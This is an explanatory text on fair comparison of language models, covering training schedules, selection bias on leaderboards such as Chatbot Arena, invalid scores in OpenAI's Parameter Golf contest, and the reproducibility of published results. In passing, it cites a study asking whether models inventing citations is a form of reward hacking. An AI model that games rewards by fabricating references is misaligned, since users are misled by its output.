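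Checkpoints can be compared soundly when both runs follow the same schedule and have reached the same point in it. *ZEMA* (2026) compares a new optimizer with another at 0.4 billion tokens, in runs planned for 3.2 billion. It notes that the comparison is valid at that point, but that neither figure is what a run planned for 0.4 billion would reach. Final checkpoints are still better evidence, since a change that mainly steadies the weights at high learning rates may lose its advantage once the rate falls.

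The warmup-stable-decay schedule removes most of the difficulty of matching training lengths. It keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. A developer can therefore get finished models of different lengths from one run by starting cooldowns from different saved checkpoints. For example, training models to 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens takes 175 billion tokens with three cosine runs. It takes 115 billion with one constant-rate run and cooldowns lasting a fifth of each length, because the three models share their early training.

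Using a constant learning rate with a final cooldown seems to lose little compared with a cosine schedule. Hägele and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens both ways, and the combined benchmark scores were 46.2 with the cooldown and 46.3 with the cosine schedule. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, gives the need to compare checkpoints at several token budgets as a reason for choosing the cooldown schedule. Meterez and colleagues avoided the cooldown by keeping the rate constant and averaging the weights over recent steps. With settings chosen early in training, their 150-million-parameter model stayed within about 0.005 of the loss of separately tuned cosine runs from then on. Their largest model, at 300 million parameters, used settings chosen at the same stage and beat the cosine runs at every length from then on.

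The open-sci-ref runs use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which lowers the learning rate over the last fifth of training. In a trillion-token run, the checkpoint at 300 billion tokens is therefore still at the full learning rate. Someone who has trained a model on 300 billion tokens should compare it with the finished 300-billion-token run instead.

### What to match

Two models can't usually be equal in every resource, so the person comparing them has to choose which one to hold equal.

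| Match | Suits | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | Testing one change at a fixed model size | Simple, and every version takes the same number of steps | Larger models get more compute, and tokenizers put different amounts of text into a token |
| Compute | Comparing whole recipes on a fixed training budget | Each recipe can use its best mix of size and length | Estimates are rough, and the resulting models may cost very different amounts to run |
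| Parameters | Testing how much a network of a given size can learn | Easy to check in the configuration file | Ignores training length, and misleads for mixture-of-experts models |
| Running cost | Choosing a model to use | Measures what the user pays | Depends on the hardware and software, and ignores the cost of training |

Matching training compute alone can pair models of very different sizes. Alibaba trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs by the formula. The same compute would train a model with about 33 billion parameters on 660 billion tokens, following the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter derived from Hoffmann and colleagues' work. The larger model would almost certainly predict text better, but it would need about 55 times as much compute to generate each token. Alibaba used far more training tokens than the rule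 suggests in order to get a model that needs little compute to run. A fair comparison would be with another model of about 0.6 billion parameters, with the difference in training compute stated beside the scores.

Some researchers prefer to match processor time. Stanić and colleagues argue that two models with equal parameters or FLOPs can train at very different speeds, because some designs make better use of parallel hardware. They measure how many tokens per second a model processes on a reference processor, then multiply by the time allowed to set how many tokens it trains on. This also accounts for the slowdown from a large vocabulary. In their tests, a small GPT-style model processed about 141,000 tokens per second with a vocabulary of 16,384 and about 46,000 with one of 131,072. The larger vocabulary's tokens were only slightly longer, so in equal time its model would train on little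 more than a third as much text. However, the result depends on the processor. A design that is slow on today's hardware may be fast on the next generation, and researchers would then have to measure the older models again.

A fair comparison covers the resources needed to run a model as well as those needed to train it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, so it needs less than half the arithmetic of Qwen3-8B, which uses 8.2 billion. However, it has to keep all 21 billion in memory, which may rule it out on a small machine. The tokenizer also affects the amount of computation, since a model that splits a page into 250 tokens does a quarter more work on it than an equally large model that splits it into 200. It is therefore better to compare the time, memory and money each model takes to process the same documents than the cost per token.

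## Choosing among many candidates and reading leaderboards

The top score among a hundred models is usually partly due to luck, so it overstates the winning model's ability. The overstatement grows with the number of models tested, even if the tester makes no mistakes.

### How luck picks the winner

Suppose a team has several models that would each get 70% on an unlimited supply of questions. The team tests each model on 2,100 questions, which gives a standard error of 1 point, and keeps the one with the highest score. By chance, one model scores 69% and another 71%. The table shows how far above 70% the highest score is on average.

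| Models tested | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the best score (points) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

These values are the average maximum of that many random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard error is 2 points, they all double.

These figures assume that the chance errors in the models' scores are independent. Models that answer the same questions share some of this error, which moves their scores up or down together and so doesn't affect which model ranks first. If the models' results correlate at 0.71, as in the earlier example of paired testing, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.71), or 0.54. The best of 10 models then scores about 0.8 points too high.

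Candidates usually differ in ability as well. If true ability has standard deviation τ and test error has standard deviation σ, luck accounts on average for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate. With σ = τ = 1 point, the best of 100 candidates leads the average by about 3.5 points, and half of that is luck. If τ rises to 3 points, the lead is about 7.9 points, and only a tenth is luck. The problem is therefore worst among candidates of similar ability, such as variants of one recipe.

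### Correcting for the search

The simplest remedy is to test the finalists on a fresh set of questions. A model that reached 72.5% by luck will fall back to about 70% on questions that were not used to choose it. The team should choose the winner on the first set and report its score on the second. If the team instead picks the best of five finalists on the fresh set, the winner's score will again include 1.2 points of luck. The second set stops being fresh once anyone uses it to choose a model.

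When a team tests many changes against one baseline, it can also correct for the number of tests. Of 100 useless changes, about five will appear to beat the baseline at a one-sided 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05%, so a gain must be about 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.6. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real gains.

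The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the changes a team accepts. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with a threshold of 0.05 × k/m, and accepts every change up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. For example, if five changes have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The team accepts the first four changes, whereas it would accept only the first under Bonferroni.

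A contest can require each new record to beat the old one by a minimum margin, so that a series of equally good entries does not move the record by luck. The margin has to grow with the number of entries, since more entries produce larger gaps by chance.

The last remedy is to stop ranking models whose scores are too close to separate. In Meister's study of tokenizers, the best one scored 0.7116 bits per byte (BPB). Because scores vary between seeds, two single runs have to differ by about 0.003 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so every tokenizer scoring up to about 0.7146 belongs in the top group. Such groups overlap, because A may tie with B and B with C while A clearly beats C. Giving each model a range of possible ranks is therefore more accurate than sorting models into fixed tiers.

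### Relatives on a leaderboard

Models fine-tuned from the same base model together provide roughly one piece of evidence about that base model, but each has a separate chance of a lucky score. If 500 people fine-tune the same base model and upload the results, the highest score among them is the best of 500 attempts.

Luck can also build up over successive rounds of fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's answers, including the lucky ones. If someone fine-tunes the top scorer, tests the results on the same questions and repeats the process with the new winner, each round can add more luck. The gains eventually slow because random changes become more likely to lose a lucky answer than to win a new one. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (2024) mentions models near the top of its ranking that were produced by more than 20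 successive fine-tuning and merging steps.

Users of that ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, complained about such models in xxyyy123's discussion thread *Brainstorming*. Merged models and models fine-tuned with DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, held the top ranks. One user compared Mistral-7B with its best fine-tuned descendant on each benchmark. The gain was 35.3 points on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and 30.6 on TruthfulQA, but only 1.1 on MMLU.

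Luck cannot explain gains of 30 points. Some of the improvement may be real, since training on mathematics does improve a model's mathematical ability, but Hugging Face found that both benchmarks had ended up in some fine-tuning datasets. Uploaders could therefore raise their average score on the leaderboard by working on two of its six tests. The base models' own scores are a better guide to which base model is best.

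### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks finished chat models rather than base models, but selection works the same way on both. The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

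P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the site's scale, a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 means winning 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names and then published only one. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the separate ranking for models that read images. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models the site ranks.

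They simulated the benefit of testing several versions by drawing the strengths of a company's versions at random around a score of 1200. The paper's main text puts the gain from testing 20 versions at about 50 points, while its summary of findings still gives about 100 points for 10. Given the expected highest score among that many random draws, the first figure requires a standard deviation of roughly 27 points between versions and the second roughly 65, so the estimated gain depends almost entirely on the spread the simulation assumes.

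Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena called the spread in the simulation arbitrary and put the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It noted that the two copies' error margins overlap and attributed the 17-point gap between them to ordinary noise. It also said that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

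Both sides are right about the noise. A 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary, and a company that can publish the higher score benefits from it. The copies' margins of error, about 21 points, imply a standard error of about 11. With that error, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high, which is consistent with LMArena's smaller figure for models with more votes. LMArena is also right that the bias fades if the chosen model keeps collecting votes. If a company chooses after 1,000 votes and the model then receives 9,000 more, a tenth of the bias remains. Dropping the votes cast before the choice would remove the bias immediately.

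If the versions really differ, the company has found a better model, and part of that model's higher score is deserved. A rival that tests only one version is still at a disadvantage, because it has to guess which of its candidates voters will like. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the operators' first reply did not address this point. He also said that the unpublished scores would help outsiders judge how well companies build models.

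A leaderboard score may not belong to the model people can download. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please voters, and the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Private testing also gives companies more visitors' questions to learn from. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On 500 questions from the site, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while its MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena replied that a language model, not people, had judged those answers. The experiment is still fair evidence that a developer can improve a model's results on one site's kind of question without improving its general knowledge.

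Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, limit companies to perhaps three private versions at a time, and retire open and closed models under the same rules. LMArena promised the smaller step of labelling a model's score "provisional" if the company tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The label stays until 2,000 new votes arrive after release.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

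Hugging Face started its leaderboard in 2023, after a team there tried to reproduce published scores and found it nearly impossible. Hugging Face ran every model itself, on the same questions in the same order, with the same hardware, settings and commit of EleutherAI's harness, so scores within the table were comparable. EleutherAI later changed the harness, and people who ran a newer version no longer got the leaderboard's numbers.

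By mid-2024 Hugging Face had tested more than 7,500 models, and the benchmarks had become less useful. The best models had reached human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Contamination had inflated some scores, and a fault in the GSM8K set-up cut off answers at a colon, which penalised wordy models. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks with six harder ones and updated the harness. To save computing time, it let users vote on which models to test first.

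It also rescaled each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100, which can change how models rank. Suppose model A gets 30% on a free-answer test and 60% on a test with two options per question, while model B gets 22% and 66%. A leads by 45 to 44 on the raw average. After rescaling, the two-option scores become 20 and 32, and B leads by 27 to 25. The rescaled average is fairer to hard tests with few options, but doubles the noise of the two-option test.

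The leaderboard closed in March 2025. burtenshaw, writing on Hugging Face's site, called it "completed, retired, dead" and pointed readers to more specialised rankings. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it as archived, with over 11,000 models evaluated. The problems that led to the 2024 overhaul probably led to the closure too. People train models to do well on a fixed public test, and replacing the tests means re-evaluating thousands of models.

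### Contests with a fixed budget

A model can rank higher on a leaderboard of published models because of a better method, a bigger budget, or both. Some contests fix the budget so that a better result has to come from a better method.

| Contest | What is fixed | What entrants improve |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | The loss to reach | Training time |
| NanoGPT slowrun | The training text | Loss |
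| BabyLM | 10 or 100 million words of training text | The resulting model |
| Parameter Golf | 16 megabytes for code and weights, ten minutes of training | BPB on held-out web text |

OpenAI ran the Parameter Golf contest from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Training had to finish within ten minutes on eight H100 processors. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, over 1,000 people sent in more than 2,000 entries, and most mentioned using AI coding agents. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed the contest's public record in *Parameter Golf*.

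| Period | Best verified BPB | Main sources of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 18–23 March | 1.2244 to 1.12 | Better scoring windows, weights stored in 6 bits |
| 23 March–22 April | 1.12 to 1.064 | Larger vocabulary, layers used more than once, better compression |
| 23–30 April | 1.064 to 1.058 | Adapting the model to the test text while scoring it |

Part of the early progress came from a change in evaluation. The baseline code scored text in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. Overlapping the blocks gave each scored token more context and lowered BPB by 0.032, about a fifth of the total improvement, without any change to the model.

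### Checking the records

The rules required a new record to beat the old one by 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. Entries that only made the code faster did not have to pass the significance test. The margin is in nats per token, so its size in BPB depends on the vocabulary. It is about 0.003 BPB with the baseline's 1,024 tokens, which average 2.4 bytes each, and about 0.002 BPB with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which average 3.7 bytes. OpenAI reran every entry on the record list. Hundreds of entries arrived on some days, so it also built an AI tool to flag doubtful ones for human review. Only 61 of the 1,478 entries with a score in Paudel and Sheshappanavar's data are verified.

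The standard had loosened by the end. In *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix*, an organiser, cocohearts (2026), accepted successive records at p < 0.25. The new leader averaged 1.06108 over three seeds, against 1.06145 for the previous record. Three further runs by another participant helped it qualify. An entrant calculated p as 0.13, and the organiser calculated it as 0.19. One of those runs reused a seed from the first three and gave almost the same score, so it added little new evidence.

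At p < 0.25, an entry exactly as good as the record has a one-in-four chance of replacing it. If ten such entries arrive with independent results, the chance that at least one replaces the record is 94%, compared with 10% at p < 0.01. The overall fall from 1.2244 to 1.058 is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the last few records is not reliable.

### Impossible scores

Several entries reported scores that no language model could reach. *Cache Is All You Need*, for example, claimed 0.0887 BPB from 622 kilobytes, equivalent to compressing ordinary web text about ninetyfold. The verified winner's 1.058 BPB is equivalent to compressing it less than eightfold.

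Many of these entries mixed the network's predictions with an n-gram cache, a table of which tokens followed which in text the program had already read. The mixed probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. If they add up to more, the program can give a high probability to every token that occurs, and BPB is no longer a valid measure. Idan3011 (2026) reported 0.3922 BPB, but the score rose to 1.5134, worse than the baseline, after another participant corrected the normalisation.

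Other programs read the test text twice, learning from it on the first pass and scoring it on the second. According to Maio's *Return to the Competition*, the organisers retroactively banned n-gram caching on 27 March, and Maio lost a score of 0.9642 that day. OpenAI found that coding agents spread such errors by copying ideas from any entry with a very good score, valid or not.

### Do the winning techniques carry over?

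Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average BPB of entries with and without each of 84 techniques, leaving out 48 entries below 0.9 BPB as suspected leaks. Almost every popular technique seemed to help, largely because late entries already contained every earlier improvement. GPTQ, a careful way of rounding weights, had an apparent gain of 0.155 BPB. Among the 429 entries below 1.10 BPB, its effect was slightly negative, and most other gains shrank towards zero.

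That cut also introduces bias. If a technique lifts weak entries just past the 1.10 line, those entries join the group and make the technique look less useful than it is. The shrinkage is good evidence against the large apparent gains, but it does not prove that the techniques do nothing.

The only technique that still showed a clear gain was n-gram backoff, a related way of mixing in word statistics, at 0.080. This finding is weaker than it looks because most of the scores behind it are unverified. Every entry in the group scored below 1.10, so those with n-gram backoff must average below 1.02, which is better than any score OpenAI verified. Faulty n-gram code had already produced false scores in this contest.

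Nobody has tested the winning combinations on large models, and several of the techniques depend on the contest's limits. Storing weights in 6 bits helped because it freed space for more layers under the 16-megabyte cap. Adapting to the test text takes extra computation every time the model runs. Improvements to training have a better chance of working on large models. For example, Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues developed in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun, was later used to train Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

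### Linking tests that different models took

Contests and leaderboards give every entrant the same test. Most published models have taken different ones, and the older tests no longer separate strong models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a common scale for them. The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model m has one capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

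score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

Suppose both slopes are 1. Model Z took an easy test and a hard one and scored 88% and 50%, so the hard test is 2 units harder. Model X took only the easy test and scored 73%, which places it 1 unit above that test's difficulty. Model Y took only the hard test and scored 62%, which places it half a unit above that test's difficulty. Y is therefore 1.5 units ahead of X, although they share no test, and the formula predicts that X would score 27% on the hard one.

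Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They chose the values that minimise the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values, and set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. The resulting estimates were 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5.

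Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their main assumption, that one number can describe a model, is false. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Google models did the reverse. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. It also tends to overrate the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

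Many of the scores come from outside sources that ran the tests in different ways, so the index counts differences between harnesses as differences in ability. The missing scores may also not be random. If a developer publishes only the benchmarks on which its model did well, the model's estimate will be too high.

The index is therefore more useful for seeing large gaps and long trends than for identifying the best model. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led it for about a year after March 2023 and that no later model has led for much more than three months. In the 2025 fit, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so they were a few months of progress apart.

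## Publishing results that others can repeat

Outsiders can find most of the faults described so far only if they can see how a score was produced. In the Parameter Golf contest, one participant could find and correct the error behind another's impossible score of 0.3922 BPB only because the program was public.

### Four ways to repeat a result

To "reproduce" a result can take an hour or a year, depending on which of four things the second team does.

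| Kind of repeat | What the second team does | What the first team has to release |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Recalculates the scores from saved answers | Every raw answer or its log-probabilities, the answer key and the scoring code |
| Retesting | Runs the same weights on the same questions | The weights and tokenizer at a fixed commit, the exact prompts, the harness configuration, and the hardware and software versions |
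| Retraining | Trains the model again with the original code | The training text in its original order, the code, every setting, the seeds and the logs |
| Reimplementation | Writes new code and tests the same claim | A precise claim, a full description of the method, the size of the gain and the conditions in which it appeared |

Rescoring finds arithmetic errors, as well as correct answers that the extraction rule missed. Retesting also finds settings that the first team forgot to report. Retraining shows whether the recipe is complete and, with a new seed, whether the original run was lucky.

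Only reimplementation reliably catches a bug in the original code. Rerunning the software that dropped carriage returns in Meister's study, for example, would have given the same flattering score. But a failed reimplementation is harder to interpret, because the original claim may be wrong or the second team may have missed an important detail.

### Rescoring and retesting

Rescoring takes very little work if the answers are available. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, includes all the models' answers, the judgements on them and every result file. Its full question set is private to keep it out of training data. The public files include a hash of the set, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so reviewers who request the questions can check that they received the right ones. Outsiders cannot exactly repeat two parts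 of the analysis, because those parts need the text of the questions.

Retesting depends on good records, and software keeps better records than people do. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), every run wrote a file listing the harness and model commits, the processor and the software versions. Testers can also record versions afterwards. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used the default versions of its models from Hugging Face and lists the hash of each copy in a table.

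Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, retested three models on 14 benchmarks for which Stanford's HELM had published its records, and compared the results question by question. Most scores agreed, but the exceptions had several causes:

- On a test of matching product listings, the two runs had no questions in common. A change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same instructions picked different examples.
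- On a reasoning test, HELM's saved answers from a Pythia model were empty and scored zero. The new run produced real answers, with low scores above zero.
- On a test of factual recall, about 92% of scores matched, which is consistent with random sampling of the answers.

Identifying what differed required the saved answers, because an average score would have shown only that there was a difference. Some smaller differences remained unexplained because nobody had recorded how HELM's models were run.

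### Projects that release enough to retrain

EleutherAI's Pythia (2023) set the pattern for publishing results that others can repeat. It has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each model and tools to rebuild the exact sequence of training text, so researchers can work out which text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) still uses Pythia alongside newer open models, but leaves out sizes below 410 million parameters because they perform poorly.

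Ai2's Olmo 3 is the strongest current example of published results that others can repeat. Ai2 publishes the text, code, logs and checkpoints from pre-training, along with a separate model after each stage of tuning. In early October 2026, anyone could download them without asking permission. Ai2's own tests suggest that openness need not reduce quality much. *Olmo 3* reports that the 32-billion-parameter base model beat other fully open models of its size by at least ten points on mathematics and code, and came within a few points of strong models whose training text is secret.

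*SwaFlow* (2026) also uses Ai2's corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, to train experimental models that turn random noise into text. The corpus licence allows redistribution, and the release includes the data order and 386 saved training states. Researchers can resume training from any of these states, whereas an ordinary checkpoint may hold only the weights.

Some releases described as fully open contain less. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the chip maker AMD, lists the data mixtures along with code, settings and checkpoints from each major stage. A list of datasets and proportions is enough for retraining only while the same versions remain available.

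### Marin's public laboratory notebook

Marin, a project that began at Stanford, publishes its research as it happens. The team opens a public GitHub page for each experiment and links it to the code and live training logs. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* gives one-line conclusions for many of the experiments, such as that Llama 3's tokenizer was the best of those tried.

This reveals decisions that a finished paper tends to leave out. The Marin team says it decided the phases of its 8-billion-parameter run along the way, in response to deadlines and new datasets, rather than planning them in advance. According to the Marin retrospective, the team changed the batch size to 7,680 during the 32-billion-parameter run because it had three blocks of chips and needed a number divisible by three. It returned to 8,192 on different hardware. The loss also jumped more often than in the smaller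 run, and outsiders disagreed publicly about whether the model would fail.

Anyone retraining that model would have to repeat every such change. The record makes this possible in principle, but the original training was not a controlled experiment. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 benchmarks. The two models differ in training data and training length, so nobody can attribute the lead to any one choice.

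The team has since begun to publish forecasts. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The team announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before the launch, and the finished run's loss was lower. By the six-operations formula, the run covered about a trillion tokens. Fitting a scaling law to a finished run is easy, so a public forecast made beforehand is much better evidence that the team understands its recipe. However, this is one run, and the loss figure applies only to Marin's tokenizer and test text.

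### Attempts to retrain published models

Researchers have tried to reproduce BERT more often than other models. On most GLUE tasks, Google's original scored much like the 25 copies in *The MultiBERTs*. Nityasya and colleagues trained a version that scored 1.1 points below the published figure, but they left out one of BERT's two training tasks, judging whether one sentence follows another, because earlier work had found it unhelpful. The gap could come from that change, from the rebuilt training text or from chance.

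When the training text is secret, others have to approximate it. Meta described the training text for its first LLaMA models but did not release it, so a group of organisations rebuilt it from the description as RedPajama. In 2023 two researchers at Berkeley, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, trained OpenLLaMA on that text and came close to LLaMA's scores on most benchmarks. But their first tokenizer, unlike LLaMA's, merged repeated spaces when normalising text, which damaged the model's ability to write code, where indentation carries meaning.

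Old models have become cheap to imitate. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model the size of the largest GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so he used newer public text, which made this closer to a reimplementation than a retraining.

Nobody seems to have published a full independent retraining of Olmo 3 or Marin, probably because of the cost. At Allen-Zhu's figure of $100,000 to train 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, Olmo 3 7B would cost roughly half a million dollars. Saved training states allow a much cheaper check. If a state is saved every 40 billion tokens, as in most of the SwaFlow runs, an outsider can retrain from one state to the next and compare the results. For a six-trillion-token run, this takes under 1% of the compute needed for a full retraining.

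### Why the same code gives different weights

Fixing the seed removes the deliberate randomness from training, but two runs can still end with different weights. One cause is the rounding that makes a model's answers vary at zero temperature. In training, many processors each calculate part of an update, and the software adds the parts in an order that can depend on the number of processors. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum, and therefore slightly different weights. The next update starts from those weights, and over thousands of steps the two runs drift apart.

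Interruptions are another cause. Long runs stop when hardware fails, and a careless restart may skip or repeat text, or lose the state of the random number generator. New software versions and different types of processor also change how the arithmetic is done.

Engineers can now remove most of these differences when the hardware and software stay the same. Google describes Marin's restarts as deterministic, meaning that an interrupted run continues exactly as it would have without the interruption. Removing the differences across types of hardware is harder. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh obtained identical weights on three kinds of NVIDIA processor by calculating with extra digits, rounding often and sharing the doubtful rounding decisions between machines. Their language model had only 117 million parameters, and the extra digits slow training.

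Reproducing a model's exact weights helps with tracing a bug or checking that a developer trained on the text it named, but it isn't necessary for comparing two recipes. The result has been reproduced if the retrained model differs from the original by no more than a change of random seed would cause.

### Shared records of test results

Published scores are hard to check partly because every harness, leaderboard and paper stores them differently. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever, a common file format with a public store of results. Each record lists who ran the test, the model tested, the software used to run it, the settings, and what the score measures. An optional second file holds every prompt and answer. Programs convert output from lm-eval, HELM and Inspect (the UK AI Security Institute's harness) to this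 format.

By 4 May 2026 the store held over 200,000 results for 22,235 models. It keeps conflicting scores side by side, including the two MMLU results for LLaMA 65B that differed by 15 points. It can also distinguish scores that have the same name but were calculated differently. For example, Batzner and colleagues give perplexities of 10.86 and 12.29 for the same Meta model on the same text. The total loss was identical, but one program divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

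The format accepts incomplete records, which brings in more results but leaves gaps where testers did not record details. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 27% of records identify the software or service that ran the model, and 23% give the temperature. Reusing the records also saves money, because rerunning all the tests would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, contributors can now display a score on the model's page with a link to the full record.

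*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a display to this store that flags missing information. In June, 96.5% of about 102,000 results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so most scores have had no outside check. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developer had filled in none of the settings and the outsider had filled in 16.6%.

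In a November copy of the EvalEval Coalition site, 78% of 134,652 results are missing a setting. That figure counts only the settings that apply to each test, and the collection has grown, so the fall in the percentage may not mean that reporting has improved.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists 100 questions about how a developer builds, tests and distributes its models. Several are directly relevant to repeating results, including whether outsiders could rebuild the training data from the developer's description, whether the training code is public, and whether the developer measured overlap between training text and tests.

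Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100 for 13 companies, 17 points lower than the year before. Part of the fall comes from stricter questions, but the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. IBM scored 95. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish their model weights.

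The index's total score is a poor guide to whether anyone can repeat a company's results, because 36 of the questions cover matters such as usage policies and government contracts. The answers on data, code and evaluation are more useful. The index also leaves out non-profit projects such as Olmo and Marin, so it provides little information about the best practice available.

### Recommendations and their fate

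Aßenmacher and Heumann rated access to the training text as crucial for reproducibility but difficult to provide, and found that no paper they examined reported how long tuning took. Nityasya and colleagues wanted public corpora in several sizes, because the best method for a short training run may not be the best for a long one. They also wanted new editions as the text ages. Under their proposal, a company could still train its best model on secret data and also release a version trained on a standard corpus.

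| Recommendation | Made by | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One public corpus for all pre-training comparisons | Aßenmacher and Heumann | Partly taken up: there are many good public corpora, but no single standard |
| A standard measure of compute | Aßenmacher and Heumann | Partly: readers can estimate it when a developer gives parameters and tokens |
| A report of the tuning method and time | Aßenmacher and Heumann | Rare |
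| Public corpora in several sizes | Nityasya and colleagues | Taken up by researchers, as in DataComp-LM's five scales |
| An extra release trained on a standard corpus | Nityasya and colleagues | Not taken up by the makers of Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek |
| Equal tuning of baselines | Nityasya and colleagues | Uneven: Allen-Zhu found a 2.5-point gain from better tuning of a baseline in 2026 |

Academics and non-profits have done most of what they could do alone. The extra release would help comparisons most, because it would separate the effect of a company's training method from the effect of its data. But it requires the company to spend compute on a model that will look worse than its flagship.

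### Reasons for holding back

A full release costs money. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. A checkpoint for resuming training usually stores each weight and its two running averages in 32 bits, which takes about 384 gigabytes. A hundred such checkpoints take up about 38 terabytes, and someone has to host and document them.

Copyright is a harder obstacle. BooksCorpus disappeared from public download, and in 2023 the hosts of the Pile's collection of pirated books removed it after a complaint, so even Pythia's training text is no longer fully available from its original source. Using only openly licensed text lowers quality for now. The two openly licensed corpora in the open-sci-ref baselines, Comma and Common Corpus, ranked lowest of the nine compared. Developers can instead publish page addresses and filtering code, but pages change or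 disappear. Identifiers for pages in Common Crawl's archive remain usable for longer.

Companies also fear helping competitors, and good data filters are among their most valuable secrets. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal, though IBM is not competing to build the strongest model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends on each company's own priorities, because the industry has little incentive to be open. The risk of misuse is the strongest argument against publishing the weights of a very capable model, since nobody can recall them and users can train away the safeguards. This argument is weak for a one-billion-parameter model in a tokenizer study.

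None of these reasons explains why a developer would leave out the temperature or the number of worked examples. Publishing such settings takes almost no effort and reveals no training secrets.

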